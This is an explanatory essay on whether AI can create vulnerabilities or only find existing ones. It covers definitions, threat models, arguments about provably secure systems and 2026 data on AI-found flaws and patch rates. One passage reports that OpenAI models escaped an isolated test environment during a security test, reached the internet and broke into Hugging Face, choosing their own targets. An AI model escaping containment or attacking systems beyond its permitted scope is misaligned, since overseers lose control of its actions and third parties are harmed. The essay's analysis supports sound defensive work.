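# Whether AI Can Create Vulnerabilities in Secure Systems, and the Limits of AI Vulnerability Discovery

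## What a vulnerability is and what creating one would mean

Computer security is the practice of keeping people from using computers and their data in ways the owners did not intend. Break-ins usually depend on an opening the owners overlooked, and until recently finding one took skilled people a great deal of time. AI systems can now do much of that searching, and people disagree about how much danger this adds. Many say that AI cannot break a secure system because it only finds flaws that already exist. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "secure" and "create" mean.

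### The basic terms

An online bank account can show what the terms mean. A customer logs in with a password. If she forgets it, she phones a reset desk, where a clerk checks who she is and sets a new one. The login and the reset desk both rely on a server, the bank's computer that runs the login software and keeps the account records. The bank wants only the customer to be able to get into her account.

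A vulnerability is a gap between what a system should allow and what it does allow, which an attacker can use. The gap can be in a server's software. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes a mail program whose login code mishandled very long usernames, a kind of error that can let an outsider run commands on the server. The gap can also be in a procedure, such as a bank's clerks resetting the password for any caller who knows the customer's date of birth. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST collects more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, and most of them cover procedures and controls as well as code, so they include the bank's reset procedure. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, uses a narrower definition. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability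 as a weakness in a product, which excludes the bank's procedure.

Somebody has to decide what a system "should" allow. *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, a long-running US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, refers to an "explicit or implicit security policy". The implicit part matters because no bank writes down everything it forbids. Arbaugh and his co-authors acknowledge that the judgement is subjective and that one person's feature may be another's vulnerability. If the bank lets customers choose six-letter passwords, for example, reasonable people could call that either a convenience or a flaw.

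An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, and finding a vulnerability does not guarantee that an exploit can be built. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an AI model by employees of Anthropic, the company that made it. The model found a memory error in software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers, but it could not build a working exploit from the error. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) puts the share of catalogued vulnerabilities that are ever exploited in real attacks below 6%.

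A zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. RAND includes any vulnerability without a public fix, while NIST's entry *zero day attack* covers only attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. A latent flaw is a narrower term for a vulnerability that nobody, including attackers, has found. A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. After the maker releases a patch, organisations that use the software still have to install it, which can take a while because careful ones test it first.

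A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The CVE Program requires the vulnerability behind each entry to become public, so latent flaws cannot appear there. A rising number of CVEs therefore shows that people are finding and reporting more flaws, but not necessarily that software contains more of them.

Finally, the threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to see, touch and do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the usual threat model for the internet, in which the attacker controls nearly all of the network between two computers but neither computer. In the bank example, this attacker can read and alter anything sent between the customer's laptop and the server, but has not infected the laptop. Rescorla and Korver want designers to write down such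 assumptions partly to rule out some threats, because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough determination and resources.

A small change in the threat model can change whether the same system counts as secure. Suppose a customer's password is six random lowercase letters, one of about 309 million possibilities, and the login page locks after ten wrong tries. A stranger guessing through that page has almost no chance, but one who has copied the server's file of scrambled passwords can test all 309 million on his own machine, where no lock applies.

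### What people mean by "secure"

When a bank tells customers that their accounts are secure, it may mean only that nobody knows of a flaw. This everyday sense of "secure" resembles what Arbaugh et al. call a "hardened" system, one with every available security correction installed. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a system with no known vulnerability might be safe, or might have one that nobody has found yet, and that the two cases look alike from outside. OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, is an example. In 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that their model had found a 27-year-old flaw in its networking code that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic has also described finding other flaws that had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests.

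In a more demanding sense, a system is secure only if there is a proof that it resists attack under stated assumptions. Cryptographers give such proofs for encryption methods, and formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, offers something similar for software. Herley's example is a random password of more than 40 characters. Its safety from guessing follows from an assumption about how many guesses an attacker can make. That reasoning doesn't cover other attacks, such as using the customer's birthday to get a new password from a clerk.

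Herley also notes that only some mistaken assumptions come to light. If the bank wrongly assumes that attackers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake. But if it wrongly assumes that attackers can get the password file, and so requires everyone to use long passwords, nothing will ever expose the mistake, because the long passwords could also explain years without a break-in. Security proofs depend on both kinds of assumption.

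In the strongest sense, a secure system has no flaw of any kind, so nothing an attacker tries can cause a bad outcome. Herley quotes a similar definition from the computer scientist Fred Schneider, under which a secure system must defend even against attacks that the defender has never heard of. No observation can establish that a system meets this standard. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't show that nothing bad could have happened.

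Whether it is true that AI cannot break a secure system depends on what "secure" means. If it means free of known flaws, the claim is false, and OpenBSD is a counterexample. If it means proved safe, the claim holds as far as the proof's assumptions do. If it means flawless, the claim is true almost by definition, but nobody can show that any given system is flawless.

### What "creating" a vulnerability could mean

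Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh describe a vulnerability's life cycle, from birth, when someone makes the flaw, through discovery, disclosure and correction to "scripting", when someone packages an attack so that people with little skill can use it. The model, now more than 25 years old, is useful here because people who talk about AI creating vulnerabilities may mean birth, discovery or scripting.

The loosest use of "create" includes discovery. Suppose an AI system reads the bank's login code and notices an error that has been there since 1999. Under some definitions, the AI has created a vulnerability by finding it. In the life-cycle model, a flaw "becomes a vulnerability" when someone discovers its security implications, and one of the NIST definitions refers to a "known weakness". But this is a dispute over a word, since the code is identical before and after. The more common usage, which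 is also more useful for judging AI, allows a vulnerability to exist before anyone knows of it, so the AI system has revealed the vulnerability rather than created it.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding diagnostic code or starting again as needed. It then either reports no flaw or writes up the flaw with a demonstration that others can reproduce. Before the search, the researchers have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. Code that checks logins, like the bank's, might rate a 5. Separate copies of the model then work on separate files, starting with the top-rated ones, and a final copy judges whether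 each reported flaw is real and worth attention. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, found that a similar loop also worked on targets as different as Windows drivers, the Linux kernel and web applications. Confirming a flaw matters as much as guessing it, and *SoK* (2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, treats confirmation, including the rejection of false alarms, as an ability in its own right.

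Making a known flaw usable is a different contribution. The bank, or someone else, already knows that the login code has an error, but nobody has a dependable way to get in through it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried them most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one. An older case shows why this step matters so much. In February 1996 Jennifer Myers disclosed a flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. The first packaged attack appeared in June. Although the flaw itself had not changed, Arbaugh and his co-authors found only a little activity in the incident reports before that point and the great majority of intrusions after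 it.

The remaining sense is birth, which means adding a flaw that was not there before. An attacker or a careless helper can do this by changing the target, and programmers often do it by accident. Carlini and colleagues traced one vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, to a harmless mistake from 2003 that became dangerous only when someone reorganised the surrounding code in 2010. An AI system that edits the bank's login code could make the same sort of mistake. An attacker can also plant a hidden entrance in a software component that the bank's server loads from a supplier, which opens the account without any change to the bank's own code. This is a supply-chain attack, and the CVE Program allows such tampered products into its catalogue, though it excludes general-purpose malicious software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that a planted flaw should count just like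 an accidental one, and for the bank's customer they are surely right.

For defenders, though, the origin of a flaw does matter. If an error has been in the code since 1999, the bank has had decades to find it. When someone plants a flaw on purpose, as Arbaugh and his co-authors point out, it is discovered at the moment it is created, so the attacker has an immediate head start.

Attacks on a bank's own staff are harder to classify. Suppose an AI system imitates a customer's voice and persuades a clerk to reset the customer's password. On the broad definitions of a vulnerability, the weakness in the procedure already existed, so the AI revealed it rather than added it. If the AI instead persuades an administrator to switch off a security check for everybody, the server then allows something it did not allow before, and it is natural to say that the AI added a vulnerability.

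Advances in mathematics and computing power are also hard to classify. If the bank scrambles its passwords with a method that later turns out to be weak, attackers can do something they couldn't do before, even though nobody has touched the server. Under the CVE Program's rules, such outside changes may count as new vulnerabilities. But someone could equally argue that the method was always weak and people only learned of it later.

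### The strict claim and the practical claim

Once these meanings are separated, the common saying about AI becomes two claims. The strict claim is that no attacker, however able, can break a system that has no flaw within the attacker's reach. Breaking into the account means doing something the system should not allow. If an attacker manages it, the system did allow it, so it had a flaw the attacker could reach.

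This works only if "flaw" is broad enough to include the reset desk, since an attacker can empty an account at a bank with perfect software by fooling a clerk. "Reach" also has to cover whatever an attacker could get to by the end of an attack, including the places that one flaw opens on the way to another. For example, a stranger on the internet can't open a settings page that only staff computers can access until he has taken over a staff laptop.

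The practical claim is that AI adds no danger beyond existing flaws, which defenders can find and fix. This is an empirical question, and the claim holds only if AI adds no flaws of its own and defenders find the old ones and get the fixes installed before attackers exploit them.

The strict claim can be true while the practical claim is false. Suppose the bank's login code does contain that error from 1999, which has done no harm because nobody was able to spot it. An attacker's AI system then finds the error and builds an exploit, and the attacker steals the money overnight. The strict claim still holds, because it only concerns systems without flaws and this one already had a flaw. Yet the customers are worse off than they would have been without AI, and the bank had no chance to fix an error it did not know about.

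Knowing about the flaw might not have protected it either. Intrusions through phf rose sharply only in August 1996, about six months after the fix was available, and continued until November 1998. In cases like this, the outcome depends on how quickly attackers and defenders act. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, once they can catch flaws before new code ships, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

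## The argument that AI can only find flaws that already exist

### Who makes the claim

On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Las Vegas that companies should make the security threat from AI their first concern. He conceded that this might be annoying to hear from him, since it could sound like "you're creating the problem" and then asking everyone else to work on the solution. According to Business Standard's *Altman urges firms to prioritise AI security over productivity gains*, Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, disagreed on stage, saying that "AI is not creating these bugs" but uncovering "all of the security issues that we have developed over the past 50 years".

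The headline of TechRadar's *'AI is not creating the problem'* credits Altman with the line, but The National's *OpenAI's Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat* (2026) also reports it as Magouyrk's. Altman agreed with him, but said in the same conversation that it may be too hard to patch every bug one by one across all the software that companies depend on, and that they would need new services to watch traffic and block attacks. So he accepts that AI finds old flaws but doubts that defenders can fix them all, which the practical claim also requires.

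Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had made a similar point in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. New models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", he said in Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), and he did not consider AI a national security threat at present. But he called such models "warning shots" and said that the time organisations have to install critical patches was shrinking from days to minutes. In a speech that month, quoted in TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*, he spoke of AI speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of existing vulnerabilities.

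Magouyrk and Horne are right that AI did not create most of these flaws. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had been there for perhaps two decades before Google found it with the help of language models.

Optimists add that finding old flaws is good news. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that every long-hidden flaw that defenders discover and patch makes the whole system safer, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, holds that the supply of flaws is finite. The engineering newsletter techtrenches.dev's *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers* calls this a comforting story that "falls apart the moment you remember who else owns the tools", because attackers can run the same models on the same code and find the same flaws. This objection is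 too strong while AI companies give their best models to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but early access only helps defenders who use it. The Bloomberg editorial itself mentions a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, show how finding existing flaws can help both defenders and attackers. A coalition led by OpenAI found them with AI agents in 2026, apparently before any attacker had. Business Standard reports that within hours of the announcement, the head of the internet company Cloudflare described "millions" of attempts to exploit them, and the FBI advised owners to take their websites offline if they could not update immediately.

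### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind the claim is older than these models. In 2022 a computer scientist who posts as Darmani started a discussion titled *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate the risks of AI. The post addressed the worry that a powerful AI would gain more power by hacking into other systems. Darmani thought people could prevent this, because vulnerabilities come from coding mistakes and broken assumptions: "They are not omnipresent: someone has to put them there."

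The argument starts from the fact that an unchanged program always produces the same result from the same input in the same situation. (This includes programs that draw random numbers, if those numbers count as an extra input that the attacker doesn't control.) An outside attacker cannot rewrite the program and can only choose what to send it and in what order. If some sequence of inputs leads to a result the owner forbids, the program has a flaw, and a clever attacker is more likely to find it. If no such sequence exists, even a clever attacker will fail, because cleverness only helps in choosing inputs.

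A bank lobby might have a machine with twelve buttons, one for each month, that displays the branch's opening hours for that month. The machine can give only twelve responses, and none contains customer account information. Even a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would learn only the opening hours if all it could do was press the buttons, however many times.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants to build defences on a version of the strict claim in which the laws of physics take the place of the program's fixed rules. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that people should make harm from a superintelligent opponent physically impossible rather than just try to prevent it, because no AI can break the laws of physics, however smart it is.

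The lobby machine is easy to check because anyone can press all twelve buttons and see what happens. Nobody can check the bank's login page this way, because a single box that takes 20 characters from an ordinary keyboard can hold more than 10³⁹ different entries, and an attacker can send several in a row. Testers try only a tiny fraction of them, so a program that passes every test may still have an input that lets an attacker in. Formal verification can cover all the inputs at once, but it relies on assumptions about the specification and the hardware that may be wrong.

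### Three guesses at a PIN

Most systems also differ from the lobby machine in that they have an input that is supposed to open them. Suppose a thief has stolen a customer's bank card. The PIN is four random digits, and the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a thief who makes three different guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, or 0.03%.

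Anyone who doesn't repeat a guess has the same 0.03% chance, whether a child or a superintelligence, because nothing they could know makes one PIN more likely to be right than another. A thief with thousands of cards is more likely to get into at least one account, but that depends on how many cards he has, not on how clever he is.

The calculation relies on several assumptions, though, and banks do not always meet them.

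The easiest assumption to drop is that the PIN is random. Many banks let customers choose their own, and people choose badly. In a 2012 study, Joseph Bonneau, Sören Preibusch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge estimated the distribution of bank PINs from leaked codes and a survey of more than 1,100 bank customers. They concluded that a competent thief who guesses from the owner's birthday, which appears on some document in most wallets, could use a card from one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets, depending on whether the bank forbids obvious PINs such as 1234. With random PINs, the thief would need more than a thousand wallets. When people choose their own PINs, a better-informed guesser succeeds more often.

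If the bank also has a reset desk, a thief who fools the clerk there doesn't need to guess at all. The argument then fails at an earlier step, because a clerk is not a fixed program. Nobody can list how she would respond to everything a caller might say, and a more persuasive caller is more likely to fool her. One commenter on Darmani's post thought this made trying to build unhackable software nearly worthless, because "the least secure part is not in the code" but in people's heads.

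Finally, the machine might reveal more than "right" or "wrong". For example, it might check the PIN one digit at a time and stop at the first mistake. Guesses with more correct opening digits would then take slightly longer to fail, so a thief who can measure the delay learns how many he had right. Security engineers call this a side channel, meaning that secret information leaks through something physical such as timing or power consumption. After a wrong first guess, the thief knows whether he had none, one, two or three of the opening digits right, and he can choose a different second guess for each case. If he plans the third guess the same way, his three tries cover 15 of the 10,000 PINs instead of 3, which raises his chance fivefold to 0.15%. If the machine also failed to lock, he would need at most 40 tries, compared with up to 10,000 without the leak.

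An executive at the cryptography company PQShield, in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, expects language models to bring only modest gains in side-channel attacks, which already depend on careful measurement and statistics, and much larger gains in reading large amounts of code.

None of this refutes the strict claim, since a guessable PIN, a trusting clerk and a leaky machine all count as flaws. But someone who had done only the first calculation would have called the card safe and been wrong by a factor of hundreds. The arithmetic was correct, but it assumed a random PIN and a bank with no reset desk and no leak, which did not match the customer's situation.

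So the argument proves only that the thief fails if the bank has no flaw within reach. It does not show whether a particular bank has such a flaw, and facts about how clever attackers are cannot settle that either. The strict claim therefore does not identify in advance which banks are in danger.

### A cipher that no computing power can break

Some systems meet the condition, at least for one kind of attack. The best example is the one-time pad, a cipher that scrambles a message with a random secret key as long as the message. No amount of computing power can break it when used correctly.

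Suppose the bank wants to send a customer the PIN 4821, and they already share the random key 3597. The bank adds each digit of the PIN to the matching digit of the key and drops any carried ten, so 4 + 3 gives 7, 8 + 5 gives 3, and so on, and it sends 7318. The customer subtracts the key in the same way and recovers 4821.

An eavesdropper who sees 7318 could try every key. With the key 7318 the message would be 0000, and with 6184 it would be 1234. Every possible PIN goes with exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so trying them only gives him a list of all 10,000 PINs with no sign of which is right. If *m* is a PIN and *c* is what the bank sent, the probability of seeing *c* is 1/10,000 whatever *m* was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). The eavesdropper has learned nothing about the PIN, so if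 he already suspected 1234 because people like it, he still suspects it to the same degree. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a general proof in 1949.

The proof, too, holds only if the key is random, secret and never reused. If the bank sends a second PIN, 1234, with the same key, the eavesdropper sees 4721. Subtracting one scrambled message from the other cancels the key and gives him the difference between the two PINs. If he learns one PIN, he can work out the other. Soviet intelligence reused some of its pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

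The proof also covers only secrecy. Someone who can alter the message on its way can add 1 to the first digit without knowing the key, and the customer will then decode 5821 instead of 4821. If the message were a sum of money, this could matter more than secrecy. A defender needs another method to stop tampering.

Hardly anyone uses one-time pads for ordinary internet traffic, because the key has to be as long as everything the two sides will ever send and has to reach both of them secretly in advance. Common ciphers such as AES, the US government's encryption standard, use one short key for a lot of data. A typical AES key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. But this only rules out an attacker who tries keys one after another. AES also relies on there being no much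 faster method, which is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem would take too much computation to solve. The one-time pad is secure without any such assumption.

### Hotz and Yudkowsky

In August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Writing as geohot in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz said that search and optimisation are "not magic, they are just hard". He reasoned that since people accept that a superintelligence won't be able to crack AES keys, they should also accept that many other problems will stay very hard for it, such as designing tiny diamond robots at the first attempt.

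Yudkowsky replied in the debate that an AI would not need godlike powers to be dangerous, only a large enough lead over people. For security, this seems to be the stronger point. An attacker can read an encrypted message without cracking AES by stealing the key from a careless employee's laptop. Hotz's analogy shows that some defenses will hold, but not that enough of them will.

Hotz also expected AI systems to keep writing bugs even after they program better than he does. "If you are writing 0 bugs, you are coding too slowly", he wrote, and a competitor will win. This counts against the practical claim, because if even very able AI systems ship flawed code to keep up with competitors, there will always be new flaws to find, and the program in the step-by-step argument will never stay fixed for long.

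In comments on a LessWrong summary of the debate, *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, one reader objected that there are enough zero-days to break into almost any valuable target. Another answered with a version of the strict claim, which they credited to Hotz: if people proved a program free of every class of error, nobody could break it by technical means, "regardless of the intelligence or capability of the attacker". This commenter admitted that such proofs take an enormous amount of work, and suggested having captive AI systems do most of it and then attack the result. Others replied that real hardware does not behave exactly as programs assume. One asked whether an AI that could not get in through software would use physical force instead, and the second commenter agreed that it would.

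### Going around whatever is hardened

Darmani's critics had made much the same objection a year earlier. One of them, who had worked hands-on in security for about 25 years, agreed that proofs are useful but thought "unhackable" oversold them. If the bank spent years proving its login code correct, the critic argued, an attacker with the whole internet to choose from would leave that code alone and attack "the thing that has not been hardened". So defenders would have to harden everything before a very capable attacker appeared.

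Darmani answered by pointing to defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between an attacker and their target. The objection assumes that someone who breaks into one program can take over the whole machine or network, and Darmani said this was becoming less true. Darmani gave the example of SELinux, an add-on to the Linux operating system that restricts what each program may do. It might stop even an attacker with full administrator rights on a machine.

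The critic was not persuaded. An attacker who wants the bank's customer records and breaks into the database program that holds them already has what he came for, so limits on the rest of the machine don't matter. Many administrators also switch SELinux off because it gets in their way. The critic wrote that skilled testers hired to break into an organisation's systems almost always succeed if they have reasonable time and no artificial rules. In the critic's view, two decades of better defences had made break-ins more expensive without changing the odds much for someone willing to pay.

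This is one practitioner's experience and not a measurement, but the critic's explanation fits what Horne said four years later. The critic says human attackers are limited mostly by time, expertise and motivation, and Horne told Sky News that frontier models can "do the work of a huge number of people in an instant". If both are right, AI could lead to many more break-ins without adding any flaws, because it removes the shortage of skilled labour that has protected many flawed systems.

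Darmani had asked readers to set most of this aside. Darmani took for granted that software security could be solved, and wanted to discuss how much safer people would be from a dangerous AI if it already had been. Several commenters replied that it would help only a little, since the AI could still manipulate people. One commenter was more favourable, saying that much better security was necessary but not sufficient to contain a hostile AI.

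Another person thought that nobody was close to making the entire internet withstand a superintelligence, and that the useful work was in securing much smaller systems, such as an isolated environment for testing AI with few ways in or out. The strict claim is most likely to hold there, because a defender can hope to list everything the AI can touch. Getting that list right still takes care. The National reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped such an environment during a security test, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

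## What AI has found, what it misses and what it can exploit

The danger AI adds to systems that already have flaws depends on how well it finds those flaws and how often someone can turn them into working attacks. Most of the early evidence came from test problems, but researchers now also have many results from real software and a year of unusual public records.

### How much AI systems can do alone

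The widest review is *SoK*, which Amine Lbath and colleagues at NIST and two universities completed in November 2026. They gathered more than 50,000 papers, company reports, news stories and accounts by the people who maintain open-source programs. They searched these for cases of AI systems working on real software, then graded each case on two scales.

The autonomy scale is based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0 the AI contributes nothing, and at level 1 it only advises a person. At level 2 it carries out steps that a person has specified. At level 3 it plans and runs the whole job but needs a person to set up each target or to help it when it gets stuck. At level 4 it finishes the job on a given target with no help, and at level 5 it also chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. Having a person check the results afterwards doesn't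 lower the level.

Correctness is the share of delivered results that prove correct when the maintainer or another outsider checks them. If most fail, the system gets no credit for its autonomy. A "capable" system is right most of the time, and an "expert" system is right about as often as a human expert, usually nine times in ten. The top grade requires expert accuracy on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years.

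Lbath and colleagues used both scales to grade AI systems on finding flaws, confirming them, writing patches and checking patches. For each task, they recorded when each kind of system, from a laboratory's internal tools to models anyone can download, first reached a new grade. They found 128 such steps, 85 of them based on direct evidence from real software. The main conclusions use only those 85.

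In early 2024, AI systems mostly carried out single steps inside procedures that people had designed. By October 2025, they could do all four tasks without help and get most results right. Mythos Preview reached the top grade for finding and confirming flaws in May 2026. Downloadable models are not far behind. In October 2026, researchers used one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a production codebase, and 94.5% of the resulting reports proved true. The only evidence for level 5 comes from incidents like the one in July 2026, when the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face chose outside targets themselves and, over days to weeks, found and exploited unknown flaws in them.

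AI agents did most of the reading and grading for the review, so its grades call for some caution. When two of the researchers first graded 16 combinations of task and system type themselves, they agreed with the agents on only 10. They then stated their rules more precisely, had the agents grade everything again, and agreed on 15 of the 16. The second figure is weaker evidence, because by then they were reviewing the agents' answers rather than grading the combinations themselves. The overall trend still holds up. When Lbath and colleagues kept only results with checkable details, the date for unaided discovery moved by just two months, from June to August 2025.

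### The public records of 2026

The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share of entries rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the last four months of the count.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the entries from 2026, under 3%, name an AI system as the finder, but most entries don't name any tool. Epoch AI, a research group that examined disclosures by 21 large organisations, thinks easier discovery is almost certainly part of the explanation but not necessarily all of it.

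Two details in *SoK* do point towards AI. Software makers' entries for their own products grew 2.8-fold, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year since 2019. The makers already had access to their own code, so something else must have changed. And 70% of the credits in 2026 went to people who had never been credited before, after that share had fallen for years to 51% in 2025, so finding flaws seems to have become easier for newcomers.

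People are also reporting more old flaws. Where the age of the code is known, they reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase follows the growth of the whole catalogue, and the old flaws' share of the entries with a known age rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most entries for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but only 2 to 3% of the others.

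The speed at which software makers fix flaws has barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, gives makers 120 days to respond. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is higher, at 148 days, but it covers only 28 cases, so the rise could be an early sign of strain or just noise.

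Attacks have not come noticeably sooner. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, seems to contradict this, with a median that fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But it counts flaws of any age, including those that attackers take up years later, and uses VulnCheck's larger list. Both results could be right if attackers are reviving older flaws sooner while the fast attacks stay as fast as before.

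Attackers also had little time left to save between a patch and the first attack. The security company Mandiant found that this gap fell from an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. It estimates that in 2025 attacks came an average of 7 days before the patch.

Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for these steady times. Defenders may have handled more findings at the same pace, or attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The records are not yet enough to tell these explanations apart, so they neither support nor refute the practical claim that AI adds no danger.

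### What happened to Anthropic's findings

The best public view of what happens to a flaw after an AI finds it comes from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its work on open-source software. These were its totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
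| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Some of the reports are not among the confirmed findings. Only 1,862 went through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything, and warns that these may include false alarms. Many confirmed flaws have not reached a maintainer yet, because people have to write and check each report.

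Anthropic's "true positive rate" is 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376 findings). A firm reproduces each problem and judges whether it is real, and the rate uses the firm's judgement even if the maintainer later disagrees. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the count of real findings includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic puts the severe-looking ones first. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the supply-chain company Echo objected to an earlier version of the figure because the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. With no assumptions about the rest, anywhere from 16% to 99% of all the candidates could be real.

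One maintainer's experience suggests that the unreviewed reports are worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, 34 were public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl had rejected 19 of these as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a firm can accept a real bug that Stenberg doesn't regard as a security problem. Curl is also a single project that has been examined unusually closely.

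Critics also dispute the number of fixes. The dashboard gives 629, but VulnCheck puts it at 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the two counts measure different things. (Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.) VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that accompanies the dashboard. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

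The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed" and 4,866 as "disclosed", which together come within four of the 5,087 reports, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably still marked "disclosed". The number of new fixes depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity took the mismatch between the two lists as a sign that nobody was checking the ledger properly, which is a fair complaint even if the higher count is the better one.

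In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses his objection because each entry contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. When Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can use the hash to check that it matches what the company recorded earlier. But only 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates have an entry.

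Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws. How reports are submitted seems to affect how many get fixed. *SoK* puts the fixed share at 25% for reports that firms had reviewed and 5% for those Anthropic sent directly. Google's Big Sleep project has sent only 87 reports, and maintainers fixed 94% of them. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate AI. Maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. Some of Anthropic's reports are also recent, and some don't warrant a fix. Companies that search their own code can move faster. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

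### Why nobody can count the misses

All of these percentages describe what AI systems reported. Calculating what share of the flaws a system finds also requires knowing how many it missed, which nobody knows for real software. An AI that finds 12 flaws in a bank's login code has found all of them if there are 12, but only a tenth if there are 120. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems by how often their reports are right.

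A better search can reveal flaws that an earlier one missed. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, found in version 148. Unless Firefox got much worse in two versions, the older model missed most of them. This comparison gives only a minimum for how many flaws the older model missed, because Mythos Preview may have missed some too.

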